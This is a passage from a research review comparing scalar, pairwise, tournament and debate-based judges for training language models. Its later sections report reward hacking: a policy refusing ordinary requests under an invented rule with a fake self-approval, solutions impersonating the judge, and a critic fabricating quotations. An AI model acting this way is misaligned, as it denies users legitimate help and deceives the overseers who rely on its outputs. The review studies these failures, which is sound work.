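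The reference matters mainly because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. A sigmoid of the raw score may start on a flat part of the curve, where the policy learns slowly. Subtracting the reference's score centers the curve near the policy's starting level. In the experiments, the sigmoid did much worse without a reference than with one. A single reference worked as well as ten, whereas one random sample was the worst choice in Pairwise-RL. The settings differ too much to explain this contrast with confidence, but one possible factor is that the choice of reference can reorder the responses to a prompt only when the judge reads the response and the reference together.

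Fu and colleagues also found that the scalar model's implied win probability stopped tracking DeepSeek-V3's verdicts above about 0.8. Flattening the reward there gives the policy less incentive to seek higher scores that are no longer informative. Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, though it lowered the training reward, so the difference in effective penalty could account for some of Pairwise-RL's advantage.

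In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left out the sigmoid and subtracted a baseline from each response's score: the average score of up to five responses generated by the starting model. This shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. It can make training more stable, because the value function no longer has to learn how scores differ across prompts.

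The Pairwise-RL experiments compared newly trained Llama 7B policies with standard PPO on 100 prompts per task. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. On harmlessness prompts, the new policy won 32% of comparisons and lost 15%, with the rest tied. On summaries, it won 59% and lost 31%. Results from two separate reward models were less consistent. One preferred the new policy's responses about 76% of the time on all three datasets, while the other preferred them 74% of the time on summaries but only 54% and 52% on the other two.

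On helpfulness prompts in this study, the margin over PPO grew from 3 points with one reference response to 15 with three and 18.5 with five. An unrepresentative reference shifts the reward for every response to the prompt, and without a sigmoid that shift is unbounded.

These benefits may not carry over to GRPO, because its normalization cancels any constant subtracted from the scores of all responses to a prompt and undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and reference and 52% with the raw score, but with Qwen3-4B the raw score did slightly better, 84% against 81%. They suspect that most of the benefit under PPO comes from a more stable value function, and GRPO has no value function.

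### The missing control

The scalar experiments show that a reference and a sigmoid-limited reward can prevent severe reward hacking without a pairwise judge, but not how much of the 1.4-point gain in Pairwise-RL came from those two parts. ByteDance's standard PPO policy had not collapsed as Gemma2-2B did, and Fu and colleagues say their method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so developers need not stop training at exactly the right time. If ByteDance stopped its baseline near its peak, the reference and the sigmoid alone might have added little, and the judge's access to both responses could account for more of the gain. If the baseline had already begun to exploit its reward, the reference and the sigmoid could account for most of the gain.

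A third run would settle this by rewarding the policy with $\sigma(r_y - r_{y^*})$ from the scalar model, using the same references, the same KL coefficient and a value function that sees the reference. Comparing it with standard PPO would measure the effect of the new objective, and comparing it with Pairwise-RL would measure the effect of the pairwise judge. Xu and colleagues wrote down the formula but did not run the experiment.

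## Training on comparisons within a group of samples

The Pairwise-RL experiments compare each response with one reference answer. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, so developers can also have a pairwise judge compare the samples with one another, or with several references, and use the number of wins as the reward. With such rewards, the order of two responses can change when the rest of the group changes, but several studies report that training on them produces better policies.

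### Probabilities and win counts

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar head and a reasoning pairwise judge on the same 40,500 human-labeled examples, then used each to train policies. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 7,500 prompts, with eight sampled responses per prompt. The reward models had 3 billion or 8 billion parameters.

They first turned the judge's verdicts into rewards in the usual way. The judge compared each sample with the policy's most likely response, and the reward was the probability it gave to the sample winning. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers, the policy trained on the judge's probabilities won 31.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the policy trained on the scalar head won 30.5%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The judge had ranked labeled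 pairs significantly better than the scalar head, but that advantage barely improved the policy.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the judge's probabilities. Once the judge has written its analysis, the final label is nearly settled, so its probability is close to 0 or 1, and eight samples compared with the same response get roughly two distinct rewards. To support this explanation, they trained a model that reads one response and writes a quality label, and found that 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. This evidence is indirect because that model has a different design from the pairwise judge. They removed the judge's reasoning to get more graded probabilities, but this raised the win rate only to 32.4%.

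Their alternative keeps the verdicts and drops the probabilities. It has two versions:

1. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair among the eight samples. Each sample earns 0.1 for every other sample it beats.
2. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each sample with eight reference answers, called anchors, which a fixed reference policy wrote before training. Each sample earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

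With the same 3-billion-parameter judge, self-competitive ranking reached a 36.4% win rate and anchor-guided ranking reached 35.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts also show how much better one response is than another, but this is doubtful for self-competitive ranking. If the verdicts are consistent, the best of eight samples beats seven others, the next beats six, and so on. The rewards therefore always run from 0.7 down to 0 in steps of 0.1, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. Win counts against anchors can show the size of a gap, because two similar samples may beat the same number of anchors. But if every sample beats every anchor, the rewards are all equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

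They also present anchors as the more efficient option. Anchors require fewer comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as samples. In their main experiments, anchors required 64 comparisons per prompt and self-competition required 28. Training with anchors still took less time, 10.6 hours against 13.2, and writing the anchors in advance does not explain how training could finish sooner with more judge calls.

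### Majority voting and the repair of cycles

A judge that reasons in writing can reach different verdicts on the same comparison, so Wang and colleagues also tested running each comparison eight times and keeping the majority verdict. In self-competitive ranking, they also use the vote counts to remove cycles.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 5 votes to 3, B to C by 8 to 0, and C to A by 6 to 2. Each response has one win, so all three would get the same reward. The repair procedure starts with the most lopsided vote and places B above C. It then takes the next most lopsided vote and places C above A. This puts B above A, so the procedure discards the 5–3 vote for A over B. The ranking is B, C, A, with rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

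The procedure approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Here the ranking B, C, A contradicts 7 of the 24 votes, and the next best contradicts 9.

Repair treats a cycle as a mistake. If people really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the procedure replaces a fair tie with a ranking that puts A last. In an ablation, removing the repair step lowered AlpacaEval win rates by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. It lowered scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.3 and 1.5 points. All four results fell, but each drop is small enough to be due to chance.

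### Results on chat, knowledge and math

The table gives results for the policy that reasons before answering. MATH is a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each cell gives the score with the 3-billion-parameter reward model, then with the 8-billion one. The rows with voting also include cycle repair where it applies.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
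| Scalar head | 30.5 / 33.2 | 52.3 / 52.7 | 42.6 / 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 31.4 / 35.8 | 52.4 / 51.4 | 44.8 / 41.2 |
| Wins against other samples | 36.4 / 38.7 | 54.4 / 55.1 | 45.6 / 46.4 |
| Same, with voting | 37.8 / 40.0 | 56.7 / 57.3 | 47.2 / 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 / 39.4 | 55.0 / 55.4 | 46.4 / 47.8 |
| Same, with voting | 37.5 / 41.3 | 56.4 / 56.9 | 48.4 / 48.6 |

Win counts beat both other rewards in every column. On MMLU-Redux, though, most of their advantage comes from avoiding a drop in score. Training on the scalar head or the judge's probability lowered the policy's score by about 3 or 4 points, while training on win counts without voting left it roughly unchanged. Win counts with voting raised it by 1 to 2 points.

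The pattern was weaker with another policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Self-competitive ranking scored 58.4 on MMLU-Redux, against 58.2 for the scalar head, and 48.0 on MATH, slightly below the 48.8 for the judge's probability. Anchors did better on both tests, with 62.6 on MMLU-Redux and 51.8 on MATH.

More votes and more anchors helped further, with diminishing returns. At 256 anchors, performance leveled off or dropped slightly, which Wang and colleagues suspect is because so many anchors become redundant.

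### How much comes from ranking

The scalar head and the win counts differ in several ways. With win counts, the judge is given other responses, reasons in writing and was trained on human rationales, and the policy receives ranks instead of scores. Fewer things differ between the judge's probability and win counts because both use the same judge, but win counts use seven or eight comparators instead of one, which also changes the number of judge calls.

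Wang and colleagues addressed the second difference by giving the probability method as many judge calls as the win counts, again with the smaller judge. Taking a majority vote over the extra calls gave a 32.8% win rate on AlpacaEval, and averaging their probabilities gave 30.1%, both below the 36.4% and 35.8% from win counts. They conclude that the gain comes from how the comparisons are combined. But the extra calls repeat the comparison with one response, which does not give the same information as comparisons with seven different responses. A run that averaged the judge's probabilities over all eight anchors would show whether counting wins matters or whether having more comparators is enough.

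They also did not try the easiest control, sorting the scalar head's own scores and using the ranks as rewards. Ranking alone changes what the model learns from GRPO. Suppose the scalar scores in a group of four are 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
| Second | 1.0 | −0.52 | +0.45 |
| Third | 0.9 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
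| Fourth | 0.8 | −0.63 | −1.34 |

When one outlier pulls up the average score, an update based on scores discourages the second-best response, while an update based on ranks encourages it. If the scalar head overrates the outlier, ranks also limit how strongly the policy learns from that error. A policy trained on ranked scalar scores might therefore gain some of the benefit that Wang and colleagues attribute to comparison, without extra computation. None of the three studies in this section includes such a policy as a control.

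### One judge reading one, two or three responses

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) had the same model judge responses alone and together, a comparison that most studies lack. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 everyday chat prompts, with eight samples each. The judge was a copy of Qwen3-1.7B without this training. It always reasoned in writing before giving scores, so reasoning cannot explain the differences between the two ways of judging.

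The judge read two samples together and scored each from 0 to 10, in both orders. Each sample's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. To reduce the number of comparisons, a second version compared every sample only with one randomly chosen sample, the pivot. In a third version, the judge scored samples in groups of three.

ArenaHard 2.0 has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing prompts. The table gives win rates, with the AlpacaEval figure corrected for length.

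| Judge reads | Scores averaged per sample | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One response | 1 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| A response and the pivot | 2 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 14 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three | 21 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On hard prompts, comparison helped. The reported margins of error are about 0.8 points, so the gap between 5.3 and 8.5 is real for these particular policies. On creative writing, the margins overlap, so the four designs are hard to tell apart.

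However, the second column suggests that the gain may come from averaging. On hard prompts the win rate rises with the number of scores averaged into each reward, and a small judge's single score is noisy. The pivot version, in which most samples get two scores, did barely better than scoring each response alone. Scoring each response alone 14 times would show how much of the gain comes from averaging. *IRPM* found that averaging eight pointwise scores removed most ties and raised accuracy, so the effect could be large.

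The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, had a win rate of 43.0% on AlpacaEval, close to the 43.9% for the policy trained with the pairwise judge, but only 6.0% on the hard prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2 is larger than the judge and learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the scalar or pairwise design is better.

Aggarwal and colleagues used pairwise judges only for open-ended chat. For math, they used a 32-billion-parameter judge that read one solution at a time and was trained on the policy's own solutions. It raised the policy's average on five math competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%, compared with 36.1% for the best scalar head. A judge can check a proof or calculation without seeing another answer, so comparison may help less in math, but they did not test a pairwise judge there.

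### Tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* compares several reward designs that use the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote long research reports, which the judge assessed against criteria that GPT-4o had written for each prompt.

Its tournaments are knockout competitions. The judge receives eight reports in a random draw, picks the better one in each of four pairs, then repeats this with the winners until one is left. Each win earns a point, so a single tournament gives the reports 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. A strong report that meets the eventual winner in the first round scores 0, so the researchers rerun the tournament with new draws and add up the points. In another version, the judge sees groups of four and keeps the best two from each.

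One baseline adapts ArenaRL, a method for training AI agents on relative rankings, and shares its name. The judge compares all 28 pairs of reports, whereas ArenaRL itself uses tournaments. Each report's reward is its win rate.

The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The main evaluation used the same judge model as training. A different judge, Qwen3-30B, also scored the policies saved after 600 training steps. The tournament rows use groups of four.

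| Reward | 600 steps, training judge | 600 steps, new judge | 1,100 steps, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per report | 38.6 | 30.5 | 32.1 |
| One score per criterion | 42.8 | 24.7 | 41.2 |
| One score per criterion, each normalized separately | 40.6 | 33.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 35.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 48.8 | 38.9 | 53.1 |
| Two tournaments | 50.0 | 41.5 | 53.6 |
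| Three tournaments | 42.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Four tournaments | 49.9 | 42.7 | 50.3 |

Before training, the policy scored 32.1 with the training judge and 13.9 with the new one.

Comparing reports generally beat scoring them alone, with one exception: after 1,100 steps, a pointwise reward that normalizes each criterion's scores separately did as well as the win rate over all pairs. How developers combine and scale pointwise scores can therefore matter as much as whether the judge sees a second report.

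The advantage of tournaments over exhaustive comparison is less certain. The reported lead of 4.5 points over the strongest baseline after 1,100 steps compares the best of ten tournament settings, at 55.1, with the win-rate baseline. The pointwise baseline scored slightly higher, at 50.7, which reduces the lead to 4.4. The ten settings average 51.8, only about 1 point above both baselines. Each setting had one training run, and the scores vary erratically. In groups of four, three tournaments did much worse than two or four at both checkpoints, for no obvious reason. Scores may easily differ by several points between training runs.

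Under the new judge, all four tournament policies beat the exhaustive baseline, by 3.5 to 7.4 points. This is surprising, because the baseline has the same judge compare every pair, which should give at least as much information about the reports. One possible reason is that tournaments reward the second-best report more. A single tournament in groups of four gives two of the eight reports 2 points each, two others 1 point each and the remaining four nothing. Under GRPO, the top two reports each get an advantage of about +1.5. A consistent ranking from all pairs gives the best report about +1.5 too, but the second-best only +1.1. Another possible reason is that a position effect could distort the baseline's win rates more, because the baseline judges each pair once, while repeated tournaments redraw the groups each time. Neither explanation has been tested.

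On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, the designs' scores were much closer. The policy scored 47.3 before training, 50.4 after training with one pointwise score per answer, 51.7 with the win rate over all pairs, and between 51.1 and 52.5 with tournaments. Three of the four tournament settings scored slightly below the all-pairs win rate.

### Whether dividing by the standard deviation is to blame

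As described earlier, *Pref-GRPO*, the study of image generators, argues that dividing nearly equal pointwise scores by their standard deviation amplifies noise.

The *Tournament-GRPO* experiments partly test whether amplified noise is the main problem, because two baselines used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. If noise were the main problem, skipping the division should have helped.

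| Pointwise reward | Checkpoint | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per report | 600 steps | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| One score per report | 1,100 steps | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| One score per criterion | 600 steps | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| One score per criterion | 1,100 steps | 41.2 | 37.5 |

Skipping the division helped in one case out of four. It also makes the updates smaller, and the researchers kept the learning rate the same, so the test is not perfectly fair. But all four results without division are far below the 46.3 and 50.6 achieved with win rates, so amplified noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the judge's scores may have ordered the reports badly.

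*ReinDriveGen*, a study of generated driving scenes, reports accuracies of 95% and 91% for two designs in an ablation, but five scenes are too few to show which is better.

### When the evaluator is also a pairwise judge

A policy trained on a pairwise judge's verdicts may learn habits that such judges prefer, whether or not those habits make its responses better. If another pairwise judge then evaluates the policy, the habits count as improvement.

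This objection applies to much of the evidence for win counts. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both use a language model to compare the policy's response with another model's. Wang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval's procedure to choose which version of each policy to test, with 500 held-out prompts and GPT-4o's answers as the references. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as evaluators, which at least differ from the small judge they used in training. AlpacaEval's length correction removes one shared bias but leaves others, such as a preference for confident or heavily structured answers.

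WildBench helps to check the objection because its evaluator scores each response alone. Self-competitive ranking with the smaller judge scored 55.6 on WildBench, against 48.7 for the scalar head and 50.2 for the judge's probability. The gain is at least as large as on AlpacaEval, so it does not depend on a pairwise evaluation. But the evaluator is a language model, and its preferences may overlap with those of the training judge.

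Questions in MMLU-Redux and MATH have correct answers, so taste matters less. The comparison with equal numbers of judge calls is the most useful here. The table gives the lead, in points, of win counts over the probability method with majority voting.

| Test | How it is graded | Wins against other samples | Wins against anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | A model compares two responses | +3.6 | +3.0 |
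| WildBench | A model scores one response | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Correct answer | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| MATH | Correct answer | +0.4 | +1.2 |

The leads are smaller on tests graded with an answer key, and on MATH they are within the sampling error of about 2 points. This may be because training on win counts partly teaches the policy to please language models, or because training on chat prompts improves chat more than math. Human ratings of the trained policies' responses could distinguish these explanations, but none of the three studies collected them.

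The *Tournament-GRPO* results show how much the choice of evaluator can matter. The policy trained with one score per criterion ranked highest among the pointwise policies after 600 steps when graded by the training judge, but lowest of all the trained policies when graded by the new judge. The researchers also scored the policies three times with the new judge and took the small standard deviations, at most 0.1 points, as a sign that the improvements are stable. Those repeats measure only how consistently the judge grades the same policies, so they would not reveal a shared bias. Both judges come from the Qwen family, which makes the new one a weaker check than a judge from another developer would be.

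## How trained policies exploit each kind of judge

Training reinforces whatever earns a policy more reward, so the policy can learn to exploit a weakness in its judge even if no one has tested for it. The kinds of weakness it can exploit depend partly on the judge's input.

### Two routes to a higher reward

Some features, such as a confident tone, extra length or a claim that the answer is verified, raise the value a judge gives to almost any response. Policies can exploit these features under every judge design, including scalar heads that favor long responses and the pairwise judge in Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard test.

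Other features help a response only by changing how the judge sees the competing response. For example, a response might assert that any good answer must include code, which could lead a pairwise judge to mark down a competing response without code but not one that has it. A scalar head is context independent, meaning it scores each response without seeing the other, so one response cannot lower another's score this way.

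Let $\bar s(A,B)$ be the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B, averaged over both orders, and let A′ be response A with a feature added. The feature's gain against B is

$$\delta(B) = \bar s(A',B) - \bar s(A,B).$$

$\delta(B)$ equals $r(A') - r(A)$ for every B with a scalar head, but it can vary with B when the judge is pairwise.

A policy normally writes without seeing the comparator, so a feature that wins only against certain comparators helps only when one of them turns up. Suppose one feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% against one comparator in ten and does nothing against the rest. Its average gain is 3 points. A feature that raises the chance from 50% to 60% against every comparator gains 10 points, so the policy should usually learn that one first. A fixed reference answer makes comparator-specific features easier to exploit, because the comparator for a given prompt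 never changes. Munos and colleagues suspected something similar of the summarization policy they trained only against the starting model.

### How exploitation begins

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. Their judges accepted or rejected one answer to a math problem at a time by comparing it with the known correct answer. Earlier work had found that such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim of correctness. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 of these patterns.

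A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Here 256 is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 2.56. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.69.

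Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers measured the share of responses that fit a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They considered exploitation to have begun when that share was at least 5 points above its starting level at two tests in a row.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure appeared first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often appeared first in only 6. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in only one.

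All 12 cases occurred on hard problems because, under GRPO, an empty answer that fools the judge gets a larger advantage when few real attempts succeed. If the judge accepts two of eight responses, each accepted one has an advantage of +1.73, but if it accepts five, the advantage is only +0.77.

The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its earlier fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. In six later runs, they were added to only 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure predicted which pattern the policy exploited first each time. The experiments show that the order of discovery is predictable, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary policy would start exploiting such patterns. They also cover only one small policy on math.

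With a pairwise judge, the pattern's win rate against the comparators would replace the false-positive rate, and that win rate changes as the policy changes. No one has tested whether exposure would still predict the first exploit.

Policies can also fool a judge with fluent wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small policies with judges that read one math solution at a time without seeing the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the final sum.

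Wang defined the onset of exploitation as the point when the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had moved 30% or 50% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). No combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. A control that directly rewarded correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward probably limited that policy's gains. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even in the control.

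*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern when a model trains on its own verdicts. After one round, an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 93% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 44%, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed.

### Judges that reason and judges that do not

These judges all read one answer at a time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with both pointwise and pairwise judges on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, labeled about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 models as judges. It later scored the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts. Reward hacking would show up as a rising score from the small judge and a falling score from gpt-oss-120b.

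Most of the experiments used pointwise judges that scored a response from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote only the score. Others were trained first to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then to predict its scores. The policies trained with GRPO on probability-weighted scores. A judge that gives probability-weighted scores without writing any reasoning comes close to a scalar head.

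The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge (Krippendorff's alpha) and what happened to the gold-standard scores of the policies it trained.

| Pointwise judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold-standard reasoning | 0.86 | Fell |
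| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.80 | Fell |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | 0.86 | Fell less, but stayed lower than with 980 tokens |
| 8B, about 980 tokens | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed examples did not predict whether policies trained with it would hack the reward. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4B reasoning judge, yet its policies hacked the reward and the 4B judge's policies appeared not to. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

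The pairwise experiment used only one judge size (8B) and one policy, Llama-3.1-8B, because comparing all the responses in each group made training take about six times as long. Each response's reward was its win rate within a group of eight. The judge that gave only a verdict matched 90.0% of the gold-standard labels, and the reasoning judge matched 94.8%. Again, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge hacked the reward severely, while the gold-standard judge rated the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly against GPT-4o. In this study, whether the judge reasoned affected the outcome more than whether it read one response or two.

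### What the high scores were for

The gold-standard scores under pointwise reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then jumped. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the Llama policy had learned to mislead the evaluator by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and adding a fake assessment approving the refusal. All 100 responses they inspected followed this strategy. In a published example, the gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal full marks, although it had instructions to mark down responses written to manipulate the score. Rewriting those instructions several times did not help.

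So the rising gold-standard score did not mean the responses were getting better. Policies trained against the other judges fooled the small judge but not the large one, so comparing the two scores revealed the problem. Policies trained against these reasoning judges fooled both, probably because the small judges learned the large one's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Policies trained against judges that were trained without that reasoning did not fool the large judge. An independent evaluator would have to differ from the training judge in more than size.

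The strategy also worked against a different evaluator, GPT-4.1, on Arena-Hard-V2, where the baseline model was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, first with the benchmark's correction for style and then without it.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6 / 85.6 | 39.1 / 34.4 |
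| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8 / 99.2 | 86.2 / 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 / 31.8 | 8.2 / 8.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model matched o3, a much stronger reasoning model, and far outscored a Llama model almost nine times its size. The policies trained from Qwen models did not score as high, so the strategy may depend on the starting policy.

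The policy trained with the pairwise judge did much better on hard prompts than the one trained with the pointwise judge. It was trained to win comparisons, which is how Arena-Hard-V2 scores responses, but its judge was also twice the size of the pointwise judge. The results do not show which difference mattered.

### A second text that argues back

A second text can also help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and solved about 66% of the problems itself.

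In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The solution's reward was the share of eight votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same policy also acted as a critic, which read the solution and wrote up to 50, 100 or 150 words against it. The judge read both texts before voting. If the solver earned $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$, so the critic gained by exposing errors.

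In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training. They tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect judgment, 0 for chance) between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and counted a fall in it during training as reward hacking.

| What determines the reward | Judge's accuracy during training | Peak accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
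| One solution | Declined steadily | 72.6% |
| Two solutions, judge picks one | Not reported | Not reported; hacked faster than one solution |
| A solution and a critique | Stable for much longer | 74.7% |
| Answer key, no judge | Not applicable | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The more useful result is that debate's accuracy stayed near its peak, while the baseline's fell as its reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline.

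The 2-point lead is less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests, because that calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. Debate ran at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower learning, though that alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

By 30% of the way through baseline training, about 90% of solutions contained text posing as the judge or another reviewer, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. Debate suppressed this behavior. The critic could point to a skipped step, and the judge went through the argument in detail.

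The row for two solutions is one of the few direct tests of whether comparison reduces hacking, as Xu and colleagues claimed for Pairwise-RL. With the same judge and number of judgments as the baseline, the policy hacked the pairwise reward faster. Kenton and colleagues say the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A forced choice makes that hard to avoid, because correctness cannot decide between two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If a policy solves 70% of problems, at least 58% of independent pairs are like this. The test was preliminary, and the researchers did not study the solutions in detail.

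The result also differs from what Wang and colleagues found with image generators, where converting a pointwise model's scores into win rates greatly reduced a drift toward dark images. Their experiment kept the pointwise judge and changed only the reward, so it did not test the effect of reading two responses together.

### When the second text misleads

A critique helps only if it is informative and the judge checks it. *Debate Training* reports problems with both conditions. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for attacking them, and by late training it rarely conceded.

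The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy returned almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The solver's replies weren't fully honest arguments either, since they relied on capital letters and accusations.

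*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested critiques without training on them and found that they help under a similar condition. Critiques raised a weak judge's macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, by 7 to 16 points in three of five settings and had no effect in the other two. They helped when the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify.

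Researchers disagree on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* selects the best of several sampled arguments instead of training a model. It found that optimizing the critic added almost nothing, but that more rounds of debate reduced overfitting to the judge.

### Cases of the second route

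The critic's invented quotations are the clearest documented exploit that works only against one particular text, since a false claim about one solution does nothing against another. The critic had read the solution it was attacking and was rewarded for defeating it, and a policy in ordinary pairwise training has neither advantage.

The nearest case from ordinary pairwise training is Liu and colleagues' Llama policy. Its responses restated the user's request with extra requirements that they satisfied. In a published example, GPT-4.1 mistook these requirements for the user's and marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them. A scalar head scores each response separately, so text in the policy's response could not have lowered o3-mini's score.

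Still, the invented requirements would count against almost any ordinary answer, so they were not aimed at a particular comparator. They might also raise the response's score when a judge reads it alone, as the invented rules did for the pointwise policy. If they hurt every comparator equally, $\delta(B)$ would be constant, and the verdicts would be the same as if the response had improved. Scoring the responses alone as well as in pairs would help separate the two effects, but the researchers did not do this.

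A clean example would be a policy that never sees its comparators but learns a feature that wins against some of them and not others. None of these studies contains one, and such a policy would have been hard to detect because they report average rewards and win rates, which don't show how a feature's gain varies between comparators.
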